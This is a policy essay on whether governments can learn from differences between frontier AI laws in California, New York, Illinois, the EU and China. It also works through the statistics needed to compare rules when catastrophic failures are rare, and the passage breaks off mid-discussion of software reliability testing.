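# Learning from differences between AI rules when catastrophic failures are rare and irreversible

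## How are regulators supposed to learn from differences between rules?

In experimentalist governance, several governments or agencies pursue a shared, provisional goal by different means, compare their results as peers, and then revise the means and, if necessary, the goal. Scholars of law and politics have described it in food safety, environmental protection and many other fields, mainly in the European Union and the United States. It relies on regulatory variation, which means differences between the rules that jurisdictions apply to the same activity at the same time. The simplest evidence is outcome data, which records the harm that a rule exists to prevent, such as accidents, deaths or losses. If one state allows a practice that its neighbour bans, and injuries fall only in the state with the ban, both legislatures gain evidence about the ban's effects that they could not have worked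 out in advance.

Governments have also begun to write rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them, and those rules differ. Learning from these differences in the same way may be harder, because the failures people fear most may be too rare to count, may do their damage far from the jurisdiction whose rule failed, and may leave nobody a chance to correct the mistake. A catastrophic failure causes very large harm, whether or not recovery is possible. An irreversible failure is one whose main effects persist even after the government concerned changes the rule that allowed it. A financial crash can be catastrophic even if the economy later recovers, and the extinction of a little-known beetle is irreversible even though most people wouldn't consider it a catastrophe.

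### States as laboratories

American lawyers usually trace the idea of states as laboratories to Justice Louis Brandeis's 1932 dissent in the US Supreme Court case *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann*. Brandeis warned his colleagues against using the Constitution's due process guarantee to stop states from trying remedies for the Depression. He wrote that, if its citizens agree, a state may act as a laboratory and try new social and economic policies "without risk to the rest of the country". *The Perils of Experimentation* (Livermore, 2017) finds the idea earlier, in James Bryce's *The American Commonwealth* of 1888, and notes that education reformers were calling high schools "laboratories of democracy" by 1920.

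Brandeis's image of states as laboratories implies that other states can see how a trial turned out, and that any damage stays in the state that ran it. It leaves out most of what makes a laboratory work, including someone to decide what to measure, keep the records, and require the other states to read them. The experimentalists set out to supply these parts.

### Five steps and an ozone treaty

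De Burca, Keohane and Sabel (2014), in *Global Experimentalist Governance*, describe an ideal type with five steps. First, people with a stake in a problem come to see that they share it. Second, they agree on a framework with open-ended goals. Third, they leave implementation to local actors, who know local conditions and have wide discretion. Fourth, those actors report back continuously, and peers review the results from many places together. Fifth, the parties regularly revisit the goals and practices and revise them in light of the review. A regime that lacks any of the five steps is not experimentalist in their sense.

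In *Learning from Difference*, Sabel and Zeitlin (2007) had earlier found much the same bargain across the European Union. National ministries and regulators may pursue a common aim, such as clean rivers or full employment, in whatever way suits them. In return, they must report regularly and be compared with countries that took a different approach. On this view, disagreement between members is useful, and any consensus they reach is provisional until the next review.

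De Burca and colleagues' main example is the Montreal Protocol, which came into force in 1989 and restricts chlorofluorocarbons, halons and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. At the start the parties agreed that the ozone layer was in danger, but not on how great the danger was or whether industry could find substitutes for the chemicals. So the treaty set a first schedule of cuts, allowed exceptions for essential uses, and required the parties to reassess the controls every four years with the help of expert panels. Each country had to report its production, imports and exports of the controlled substances every year.

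Much of the learning took place in Technical Options Committees, which the treaty's designers had foreseen only vaguely. Each committee covered one sector, such as solvents, refrigerants or fire extinguishers, and brought together regulators, standard setters and the industries that used the chemicals. Their working groups visited plants, looked for ways to reduce leaks and ran pilot projects with new substances. Where no substitute would work, a committee could grant an exemption or more time. When the early arrangements overburdened developing countries and the fund that supported them, the parties developed a new system during the 1990s. A country that wanted money then had to set up a national ozone unit and write a phase-out plan for each sector.

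The treaty's committees compared substitutes and phase-out plans, and a pilot project can show fairly quickly whether a new solvent works. No country waited to count skin cancers under strict and lax rules on chlorofluorocarbons. That comparison would have been pointless anyway, because all countries live under the same ozone layer and a lax rule in one place thins it for everyone. The parties could learn from one another because they had already accepted the quantity of ozone-depleting chemicals as a stand-in for the harm, and could measure it country by country. The treaty is therefore good evidence that governments can learn how to reach a target, but much weaker evidence that they can learn from differences in the final harm.

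A threat also pushed the parties to cooperate. De Burca and colleagues call this a penalty default, meaning a fallback that none of the parties wants and that takes effect if they fail to work together. Under the Montreal Protocol, it included the threat of trade sanctions, the denial of support to countries in transition, and European Union sanctions against member states that did not hand over their data. A penalty default can also come from outside a treaty, as when a powerful importing country closes its market or consumers organise a boycott. De Burca and colleagues expect that without such pressure, reluctant parties will become obstructive.

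They say experimentalism suits problems for which no government can write a complete set of rules in advance, provided that the parties still agree on basic principles. They think it is unlikely to thrive when three conditions hold together: the parties are in serious conflict over who gains and loses, penalty defaults are missing or do not work, and mistakes are both damaging and irreversible. They do not claim that irreversibility alone defeats the method. They also say they are not assessing whether experimentalist regimes succeed, although they report that the Montreal Protocol is highly regarded among environmental agreements.

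The central promise, as Sabel and Zeitlin (2011) describe it in *Experimentalism in Transnational Governance*, is that problems found in one round of implementation can be corrected in the next. This works only if there is a next round and the problems come to light before it begins.

### Why a poor bet can be worth making

Listokin (2008), in *Learning Through Policy Variation*, also argued for experiments, but from the economics of search. Suppose a regulator must choose between two policies. Policy A is familiar, costs nothing to introduce, and yields $50 of social benefit every year. Policy B costs $20 to introduce and has a 20% chance of yielding $120 a year and an 80% chance of yielding nothing. On average, B yields $24 a year, less than half of what A yields, so a regulator who compared only the averages would reject it.

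The regulator, however, gets to choose again next year. Listokin discounts future benefits at 10 percent a year, which makes a permanent $50 a year worth $500 today. That is the value of staying with A. If the regulator tries B instead, one year is enough to reveal which kind of policy it is. Success brings $120 in the first year and, from the second year on, a stream of $120 a year that is worth $1,090.91 today. Failure brings nothing in the first year, after which the regulator goes back to A, and $50 a year from the second year on is worth $454.55 today. The value of trying B first is therefore:

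−20 + 0.2 × (120 + 1,090.91) + 0.8 × 454.55 = $585.82

Listokin leaves the first year's $120 undiscounted. If that year is discounted like the others, the total is about $584, and B is still well ahead. A failed trial costs one year of benefits plus the $20, while a successful one brings permanent benefits. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open until one knows more "option value", and a regulator who tries B is in effect buying the option to keep it. On these figures, trying B makes sense as long as its chance of success is above roughly 9 percent.

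The result depends on how quickly the regulator can judge the trial. With uniform discounting, trying B first is worth about $551 if judging it takes two years and $521 if it takes three. At four years the value drops to about $493, and A becomes the better choice. (Listokin's figure for four years is $495.06, which leads to the same conclusion.) B is also no longer worth trying if introducing it costs $200 instead of $20. Lowering the discount rate to 5 percent increases B's advantage over A from about $86 to about $226, because the years of success after the trial count for more.

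The case for trying B is stronger with more jurisdictions. If B's chance of success is only 8 percent, a single jurisdiction should keep A, because trying B is worth $495 and A is worth $500. But if a second jurisdiction of equal size keeps A for the first year, watches, and copies B if it works, its position is worth about $555, and the average across the two rises to about $525. By the same arithmetic, if one of fifty states tries B first, it loses about $5 compared with keeping A, and each of the other forty-nine gains about $55.

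Listokin therefore opposes broad preemption, in which a higher level of government displaces the rules of a lower one. Courts that judge a state's law only by whether it interferes with the expected results of national policy ignore what others would have learned from it. He thinks the most informative state laws are comprehensive ones similar in scope to the national policy, but these are also the laws most at risk of preemption under current American doctrine. In many such conflicts, he would have the national government offer states grants instead of overriding their laws. He accepts that uniform rules have benefits, and asks only that courts and legislators weigh the lost information against them.

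### What has to hold

Listokin's conditions for learning from regulatory variation include that a policy has related effects in at least two separately governed places, that people can observe those effects, and that policymakers care about what happens in both places. Combining his conditions with what the Montreal Protocol needed in practice gives six assumptions on which the case for this kind of learning depends.

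1. Failures are frequent enough to count. In Listokin's example a single year separates a good policy from a bad one. Where a rule guards against an event that almost never happens, most years look the same whether the rule is good or bad.

2. Failures appear soon. Stretching the trial from one year to four was enough to reverse the choice between A and B, even though nothing else about the policies had changed.

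3. Observers can trace failures to the rule. States differ in wealth, industry and much else besides law, and they choose their own laws. Livermore cites an objection by Edward Rubin and Malcolm Feeley, who compare decentralised experiments to a medical study in which every patient picks the treatment.

4. The harm stays where the rule applies. This is Brandeis's "without risk" clause. Listokin himself gives a case where it fails: a state may approve cheap coal-fired power because the acid rain falls on its neighbours. Those neighbours pay for an experiment they did not choose, and they no longer offer a clean comparison.

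5. The government can reverse both the rule and its effects. Listokin's preference for uncertain policies depends on this, and he recommends caution once a new policy is irreversible.

6. Someone collects the results and uses them. Under the Montreal Protocol countries had to report, and committees had the job of making sense of what they found. In Listokin's arithmetic the second jurisdiction observes the first for free and copies it without delay.

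These assumptions are reasonable for much ordinary regulation. A city that changes its parking rules will know within months whether it has made a mistake, and can change them back. Where disasters are rare or slow to appear, regulators need something else to observe. One option is near-misses, or precursors, which are events that could have led to a catastrophe if further safeguards had failed or circumstances had been different. Another is evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do, or tends to do, under set conditions. Regulators could use either as a measure, as they used tonnes of chlorofluorocarbons for the ozone layer, if its link to the final harm were as well accepted. Experimentalists have long considered hazardous industries. Sabel and Zeitlin include nuclear power among their cases, and the usual approach there is for operators to report incidents without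 waiting for an accident.

### Who runs the experiment, and who learns from it

Scholars have doubted the sixth assumption for decades. In 1980 Susan Rose-Ackerman published a formal model to examine whether federalism promotes innovation. Politicians who want to be re-elected have reason to avoid gambles, and Listokin quotes her conclusion that "few useful experiments will be carried out" by state and local governments. Livermore takes an economic point from the same article, that a state that pays for a trial gives most of the benefit to other states, so states run fewer trials than would be good for all of them.

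Listokin concedes the problem, and his example shows that it is hard to solve. If B has an 8 percent chance of success, no state that considers only its own citizens will try it, because it would give up $5 so that others could gain $55. Raising the chance back to 20 percent only partly helps. Each of two states would then do better by trying B than if both stayed with A ($586 against $500), but better still by waiting while the other tried it ($628). One of them should go first, but nothing determines which. Grants from a central government can change these incentives, as can a penalty default if it makes states worse off for staying with A.

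Livermore's own objection is about what people learn once a trial is under way. He separates deliberative information, which bears on whether a policy serves the public, from political information, which bears on votes, ideology and campaign tactics. A town that bans thin plastic bags may discover that less rubbish reaches the landfill, or that shops have switched to thicker bags. Politicians elsewhere learn from the same ban whether voters punished the councillors who backed it, and bag manufacturers learn which counter-campaign worked. Well-organised groups are often better placed than the general public to exploit both kinds of information. The town that ran the trial has no reason to count their gains as a harm, so decentralisation can produce too little useful information and too much harmful information.

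It is hard to say how much weight this objection deserves, because Livermore offers a framework and illustrations but doesn't measure how often learning goes wrong. One of his illustrations counts against it. In the mid-1990s an observer could reasonably have predicted that local smoking bans would mainly teach the tobacco industry how to defeat them. Instead, studies found little economic damage to bars and restaurants, the politicians who moved early escaped serious backlash, and the evidence helped public health groups press for more bans. He thinks a single national decision at that time would probably have suited the industry better. The objection is a sound warning, but regulators would struggle to use it to decide which experiments to stop.

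Power can also shape what regulators learn before anyone collects results. *Experimentation* (2018), a chapter in a book on climate governance, illustrates this with the Clean Development Mechanism, a scheme under the Kyoto climate treaty that gives investors credit for emission cuts in developing countries. When the idea first came up, governments disagreed about its purpose. Some cared about justice between rich and poor countries or the transfer of technology, others about low costs and new markets. While that argument continued, Norway, the Netherlands and the World Bank went ahead with trials, beginning in the late 1980s with electricity companies that paid for reforestation in Guatemala. Experts in later pilot projects worked out how to verify emission cuts per dollar invested, and in 2001 governments adopted a design developed from those projects. After a decade of trials, they had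 learned a good deal about how to attract private money and trade offsets, but much less about whether the bargain was fair to the host countries, because nobody had set up the trials to find that out.

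## Which frontier AI rules differ today, and can their effects be told apart?

California, New York, Illinois, the European Union and China each legislated at their own pace and for their own reasons, so nobody designed the differences between their frontier AI rules as a trial. The American laws are also very new. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, gives 1 January 2026 as the start of California's law. The New York and Illinois laws take effect a year later.

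The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, places most of its duties on "large frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition covers events far smaller than the worst that people fear, since an airliner crash can also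 kill more than 50 people.

New York followed with the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and in July 2026 Illinois enacted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers general-purpose models that companies place on the EU market. Companies can show they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. China has no law that singles out frontier models by size. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services apply to these models only when a company offers them to the public in mainland China.

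| Rule | Scope | Main duties | Outside audits | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on each new model; report incidents; protect whistleblowers | Not required, but developers must disclose how far outside evaluators took part | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
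| RAISE Act (New York) | Same thresholds; models developed, deployed or operating in the state | Much the same, without whistleblower protection; file a statement of ownership and contacts | Not required | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Same thresholds | As in California, plus a filing like New York's | Yearly independent audit of compliance | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Filing January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 |
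| EU AI Act and code of practice | General-purpose models on the EU market; extra duties for "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations | Document the model; for systemic risk, also evaluate it, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents | The code asks signatories for independent evaluation, with exceptions | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026 |
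| China's Interim Measures | Generative AI services for the public in mainland China | Follow rules on content and training data; if a service could sway public opinion, assess its security and register its algorithm | No private audit required | Mainly penalties under other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law; officials can suspend a service | August 2023 |

The three American laws share more than the table shows. They define catastrophic risk the same way and require a company's framework to cover the same ten topics in almost the same words. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks and lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The Springfield Business Journal reported that Illinois modelled its law on those of the other two states as part of a state-led push for a national framework. The consultancy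 KPMG, in *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), thinks the result could become a de facto national standard.

Unlike the second state in Listokin's example, Illinois did not wait to see how California's law, SB 53, worked. It adopted most of SB 53's text when the law had been in force for about six months, and California's emergency services office does not have to produce its first summary of reported incidents until 2027. States may have good reasons to copy one another early, since similar laws are cheaper to comply with, but Illinois cannot have based its decision on evidence about the law's results.

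Under all three laws, each company decides in its own framework what level of risk is acceptable and which safeguards to use, and the state can penalise it for not following that framework. The safety rules for two companies in California may therefore differ more than the rules for one company in California and New York.

Audits are the clearest difference between the states. From 2028, each large developer in Illinois must hire an auditor every year. The developer can't have a financial interest in the auditor, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents, must assess the company's internal controls, and reports any material departure from the law's requirements. The company then publishes a redacted copy of the report. Neither California nor New York requires such audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety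 Law* (2026). However, the auditor judges compliance with the law, and a company can comply fully with a weak framework.

California has since chosen voluntary assessment. SB 813 creates independent verification organisations to assess AI systems from January 2027 (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). These organisations would judge whether a model goes beyond minimum compliance, according to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee. A companion law sets up a state register of AI auditors, as CIO Dive reported. So by 2028 Illinois will require audits, California will offer a voluntary assessment, and New York will have neither unless its law changes.

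European law goes further because it requires developers of models with systemic risk to reduce that risk. It also allows much larger fines. A company with $20 billion in yearly turnover could be fined $600 million in Europe, but at most $1 million for a violation in California.

### The dispute over whether states may differ

Federal policymakers have been trying to end these differences since before the first of the state laws took effect. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That November, President Trump called for "one Federal Standard" instead of 50 state regimes, according to Jung's *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026). In December, he signed Executive Order 14365. It directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws, and it barred states with "onerous"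 ones from part of a federal broadband fund, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

In March 2026 the White House added a legislative framework, in which it argued that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon", as Biometric Update reported in *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. If a model built in one state can do damage in all fifty, its home state is not running the contained experiment that Brandeis had in mind. But this argument applies equally to weak and strict state rules, and by itself it does not establish how strict a national rule should be.

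Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that a president cannot displace state law without Congress. But differences between state rules can disappear without a court ruling. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's broad 2024 AI law. Before any court decided the case, the state replaced the law with one based on notices, and EPIC complained that important testing requirements had been lost.

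US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill called the Great American AI Act in June 2026. It would have frozen state AI laws for three years. States could still have regulated how people use AI systems within their borders, but not how companies build them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) found that the wording could displace all three state frontier laws.

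Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, objected that the draft would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes his warning that state lawmakers could no longer respond to new harms. Rep. Lori Trahan's office answered in its *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) that states would still help enforce the law. State attorneys general would share the power to enforce a single standard with their federal counterpart, so that one inactive office could not disable the law. Enforcement could then still differ between states, even though they would all be under the same rules.

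In July the two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It would require independent audits and transparency reports from large frontier developers, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, their rules for those who deploy or use AI, their protections for minors and their control over what they buy. A state could still regulate a hospital that uses a model, but could not require a new kind of audit of the company that trained it. The state frontier laws impose most of their duties in the three areas the bill would close, where a fourth state might otherwise have tried something different.

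The House referred the bill to two committees on the day its sponsors introduced it, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes first, and Democrats will control the next House. On 19 November Trahan proposed replacing Section 9(b) with "floor" preemption, which overrides state laws weaker than the federal one and keeps stronger ones. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. It may be hard to decide which laws are stronger, because a state law with strict whistleblower protection and no audits could be stronger than the federal law in one respect and weaker in another.

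Three days after Trahan's proposal, the National Governors Association asked for a national framework that preserves a role for the states. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that the governors want Washington to oversee national and international risks, and states to govern the use of AI in areas they already oversee. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, took a similar position at a conference on 1 December. He defended state AI laws, calling the states "laboratories of democracy" whose trials give Congress examples to build on. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he too would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, but wants states to keep authority over matters such as fraud, deepfakes and children's safety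 online.

With this concession, the laboratory argument no longer covers the subject of SB 53 and its copies. Fiefia's position is not entirely consistent, since his own Utah bill would make AI companies publish safety protocols and report incidents, much as the frontier laws do. States also do not always give their cities the freedom they claim from Washington. California and Illinois both forbid local governments to regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois's ban is the broader of the two.

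Industry wants one standard mainly because of cost. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told the same conference that states may define AI products differently, and that conflicting laws could drive some services out of a state and burden small businesses most. In November 2025 his association's chief economist, using the association's own assumptions, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption.

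These arguments are stronger against state AI law in general than against the frontier laws. The association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, on all kinds of subjects, but the three frontier laws use the same thresholds and almost the same definitions, and they place most of their duties on companies with revenue above half a billion dollars. Scott Peters, a Democratic congressman who supports the FRONTIER Act, nonetheless praised it for replacing a patchwork of fifty states with uniform standards (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte). So far, a patchwork of frontier laws is mostly a prediction. It could become real if more states pass frontier laws and stop copying existing ones, which is also what people who favor state experiments should hope for.

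No speaker at the December conference was confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year. Fiefia and Butler doubted it, and Schruers expected some movement but questioned how comprehensive any law would be. The differences between AI rules will probably last beyond 2027, but whether anyone could learn from them is a harder question.

### One model under several rules

To judge a rule by its results, an observer has to compare a place that has the rule with a similar place it doesn't affect. Unaffected places are hard to find for frontier AI rules, because a few companies each train a model at great expense and sell it almost everywhere.

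Suppose that a company sells the same AI model in two states of equal size, North and South, and that misuse of the model causes 10 serious incidents a year in each. North passes a law requiring the company to find and block the most dangerous uses, and doing so halves the number of incidents. If the company built a separate model for each state, North would have 5 incidents a year and South 10, and the difference would measure the law's effect. But the company ships the safer model to both states, so each has 5. Someone comparing the two states would see no difference and might conclude that the law failed, even though it prevented 10 incidents a year, 5 in each state.

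Statisticians call this interference, meaning that one unit's outcome in a study depends on another unit's treatment. For example, vaccinating some children in a class can also protect the unvaccinated ones, which makes the vaccine look weaker than it is. The comparison can mislead even when only part of the effect carries over. If South gets four fifths of North's improvement, it records 6 incidents to North's 5, and the observer sees only a fifth of the law's true effect in North.

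Companies could avoid this problem by making a safer version for North alone, but harm that crosses borders would bring it back. Suppose North's users now cause 5 incidents a year and South's users 10, and half of each group's victims live in the other state. Each state then has 7.5 victims a year on average, and the gap is again zero. The observer could fix this by counting incidents by where the user was instead of where the victim lived, but someone would have to trace the user, which may be difficult after a cyberattack.

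How much of an improvement spreads depends on a company's incentives. If making a second version would cost more than obeying the strictest rule that binds it everywhere it operates, the company will tend to build a single version that meets that rule. People often call this the Brussels effect, because EU rules shape so many products sold elsewhere. Training a second frontier model to take advantage of a laxer state's rules would rarely pay, but turning off a feature or delaying a launch in one country is cheap.

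Delay distorts the comparison in the other direction. If the company responds to North's law by keeping the model out of North for a year, North may record no incidents while South records 10. The law then looks twice as effective as it would have been if the company had stayed and complied, although North's users have simply lost the product and its benefits. Something like this happened in spring 2023, when OpenAI blocked its chatbot ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after the country's data protection authority intervened. The authority could have learned little from a count of harm in Italy during those weeks about how safe ChatGPT would be under the conditions of its return.

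A law's effect is also harder to detect when another law imposes the same duty. Suppose South adopts the same law as North. If North then repeals its law, the company still has to satisfy South, and both states still record 5 incidents. The same happens if only South repeals. Each law therefore appears to have no effect, although repealing both would bring back 10 incidents a year in each state. California, New York and Illinois are close to this position wherever their laws impose the same duty. Evidence that one of these laws could be repealed without harm would not justify a federal law that displaced all three.

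Comparing the years before and after a law doesn't require a state without the law, but it does require that little else changed at the same time. The RAISE Act, Illinois's filing duty and California's voluntary assessments all begin on 1 January 2027, about five months after the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. If developers become more careful in 2027, nobody will be able to tell from the dates alone how much each rule contributed. New models with different abilities and dangers will also have replaced old ones.

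One could compare companies instead of places. SB 53 requires a safety framework only from developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so smaller developers of frontier models might serve as a comparison group. But there are few of them, and they differ from the larger ones in staff, customers and computing power, not just in the rules they face. Some may also publish frameworks voluntarily.

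China seems to offer a better contrast, because the leading American companies do not offer their chatbots in mainland China and Chinese companies develop their own models under Chinese rules, though the two groups also differ in their access to chips, their customers and their politics. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the trained numbers that make a model work. Anyone abroad can download these, so a Chinese model could cause harm in Illinois. The Interim Measures also exempt development that never reaches the public in China.

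### What still varies from place to place

The effects of different states' rules are hardest to tell apart when the rules change how a model is trained. If a developer trains a model to refuse help with weapons, the model will refuse in every state. Anyone, including people in Texas, can also read the framework that California requires a company to publish.

Jurisdictions still differ in what companies must file, who checks the filings, how vigorously officials enforce the law, and what conditions a product must meet before release. In New York and Illinois, a large developer may not operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue that brings a company under the law. A penalty that small is unlikely to make anyone withdraw a model, and filing is simple. A government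 that required an expensive test before release would create a larger difference, but it would also delay more products.

Incident reporting allows a surprisingly clean comparison of the rules. When a model causes a serious incident, the company may have to report it to several states under different procedures and deadlines. The company, model and event are the same, so any difference between the reports must come from the rules or from the officials who apply them. States could compare the reports to learn which questions produce useful answers. The reports will differ less if the company writes one for the shortest deadline and sends it to every state. Federal rules could reduce the differences further, because all three laws let state officials accept equivalent federal incident reporting in place of their own.

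Someone would also have to compare the reports. New York's new office may share incident reports with other governmental entities at its discretion. California and Illinois may share theirs with their own legislatures and governors, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but their laws do not mention regulators in other states. Each state will produce a yearly summary, but none of the laws creates the joint review that De Burca and colleagues' model requires.

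Illinois's audits could reveal more than any of these filings, because outside auditors will see the documents behind a company's public statements. Their effect will still be hard to measure. From the start of 2028, every large developer the law covers must be audited, which leaves no comparable group without audits, and the audits may improve a company's conduct in every state at once. If auditors find many breaches in the first year, that may be because companies have become more careless or because nobody had looked before. California's voluntary assessments in 2027 could supply a partial baseline, but the companies that volunteer are likely to be those with the fewest breaches.

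## How many failures does it take to tell a good rule from a bad one?

Suppose every jurisdiction had its own AI models, no harm crossed a border, and officials recorded each catastrophe under the rule that applied. An observer comparing two rules would still have to see enough catastrophes to rule out luck.

In the running example, catastrophes happen on average once per 100 jurisdiction-years under rule A and once per 200 under rule B. A jurisdiction-year is one jurisdiction living under one rule for one year. The rates are invented, since nobody knows the real ones for frontier AI. Rule B halves the risk, which would be an impressive result for any safety law, but an observer doesn't know the rates and can only count catastrophes.

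### What a clean record proves

Statisticians usually describe rare events with the Poisson model, which takes its name from the French mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson. It assumes that events strike independently of one another and at a steady average rate. If a period would see m events on average, the chance of seeing exactly k of them is:

e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!

Here e is about 2.718, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. For k = 0 the formula becomes e^(−m), which is the chance of no failures.

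In 100 jurisdiction-years, rule A produces one catastrophe on average, so the chance of having none is e^(−1), or 37%. Rule B produces half a catastrophe on average, so the chance of having none is 61%. Fifty states, half of them under each rule, would accumulate 100 jurisdiction-years under each in four years, which is also the interval between reviews under the Montreal Protocol. At the first review, there is a 47% chance that A, the worse rule, has had more catastrophes, a 35% chance of a tie, and an 18% chance that B has had more.

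A clean record does put an upper bound on a rule's plausible failure rate. If a rule causes catastrophes at a rate of r a year, the chance of n clean years is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. After n clean years, we can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n a year, a result known as the rule of three. Ten clean years under B give an upper bound of 0.3 a year, or three catastrophes a decade, which is sixty times B's true rate. It would take 300 clean years to show that B is no worse than A, and 600 to bring the bound down to B's true rate, but B has only a 5% chance of staying clean for 600 years.

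We can also weigh a clean record by comparing how well two hypotheses predict it. Suppose everyone agrees on A's rate, but one official thinks B halves the risk and another thinks it makes no difference. The first official would give ten clean years under B a 95.1% chance, and the second 90.5%. The ratio of these chances, about 1.05, is how strongly the record supports the first official's view over the second's. Someone who began undecided, at 50%, should now be 51% confident that B halves the risk. After a hundred clean years, the ratio would be about 1.65 and that confidence should be 62%.

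| Clean years under B | Upper bound on B's rate (95% confidence) | Odds factor for "B halves the risk" over "no difference" |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 in 10 years | 1.05 |
| 100 | 3 in 100 years | 1.65 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 years | 4.5 |
| 600 | 1 in 200 years | 20 |

If B halves the risk, a catastrophe is half as likely in any given year. One catastrophe under B would therefore halve the odds that B is safer, cancelling the evidence from about 139 clean years. That is still weak evidence against B, but people who have just lived through a disaster will probably treat it as much stronger.

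### Sixty-eight catastrophes

Researchers usually fix two error rates before comparing rules. A two-sided 5% test has a 5% chance of reporting a difference, in either direction, when the rules are equally safe. A test with 80% power has a 20% chance of missing a difference of the size they are looking for.

If both rules have the same exposure, the observer only needs to look at how the catastrophes divide between them. Under equally safe rules, each catastrophe is as likely to fall under A as under B. If A is twice as dangerous, two thirds of them will fall under A. The task is like telling a fair coin from one that lands heads two times in three. With p as the share expected under A, the total number of catastrophes required is approximately:

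D = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(p × (1 − p)))² ÷ (p − 0.5)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With p at two thirds, D is about 68, with about 45 catastrophes under A and 23 under B. One year under A and one year under B together produce 0.015 catastrophes on average, so 68 would take about 4,500 years under each rule. With 25 states under each rule, that would take about 180 years.

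A bigger difference is easier to find. If B cut the risk by 90%, about 9 catastrophes would be enough, but waiting for them would still take about 820 years under each rule because B would produce so few. A regulator could also accept weaker evidence, and often should, since 5% and 80% are only conventions. But a regulator who accepted a 20% chance of a false alarm and a 50% chance of missing the difference would still need about 15 catastrophes and nearly 1,000 years.

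The number of failures needed depends on how much the rules differ, and the waiting time depends on how often failures happen. If the events were a hundred times more frequent, as minor accidents or near-misses might be, the observer would still need 68 of them, but collecting them would take 45 years under each rule. With 25 states under each rule, it would take less than two years.

All these figures also assume that failures in different jurisdictions are independent, which is unlikely in the frontier AI market. When one company sells the same model in fifty states, a flaw in that model can cause harm in many of them at once. If each failure struck ten states together, 68 entries in the record would come from only about seven separate failures.

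### Engineers reached the limit first

Aircraft designers faced this arithmetic when they began to rely on software for safety. Civil aviation standards commonly require fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and the software is only one of many critical systems on board.

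In the same year, two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to check such a requirement by testing. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, a tester with one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would be 114 years, and one failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

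One shortcut is to fix each bug as it appears and use the trend to predict later reliability. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 fixes. But finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years of testing, because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up early and the remaining ones rarely cause failures.

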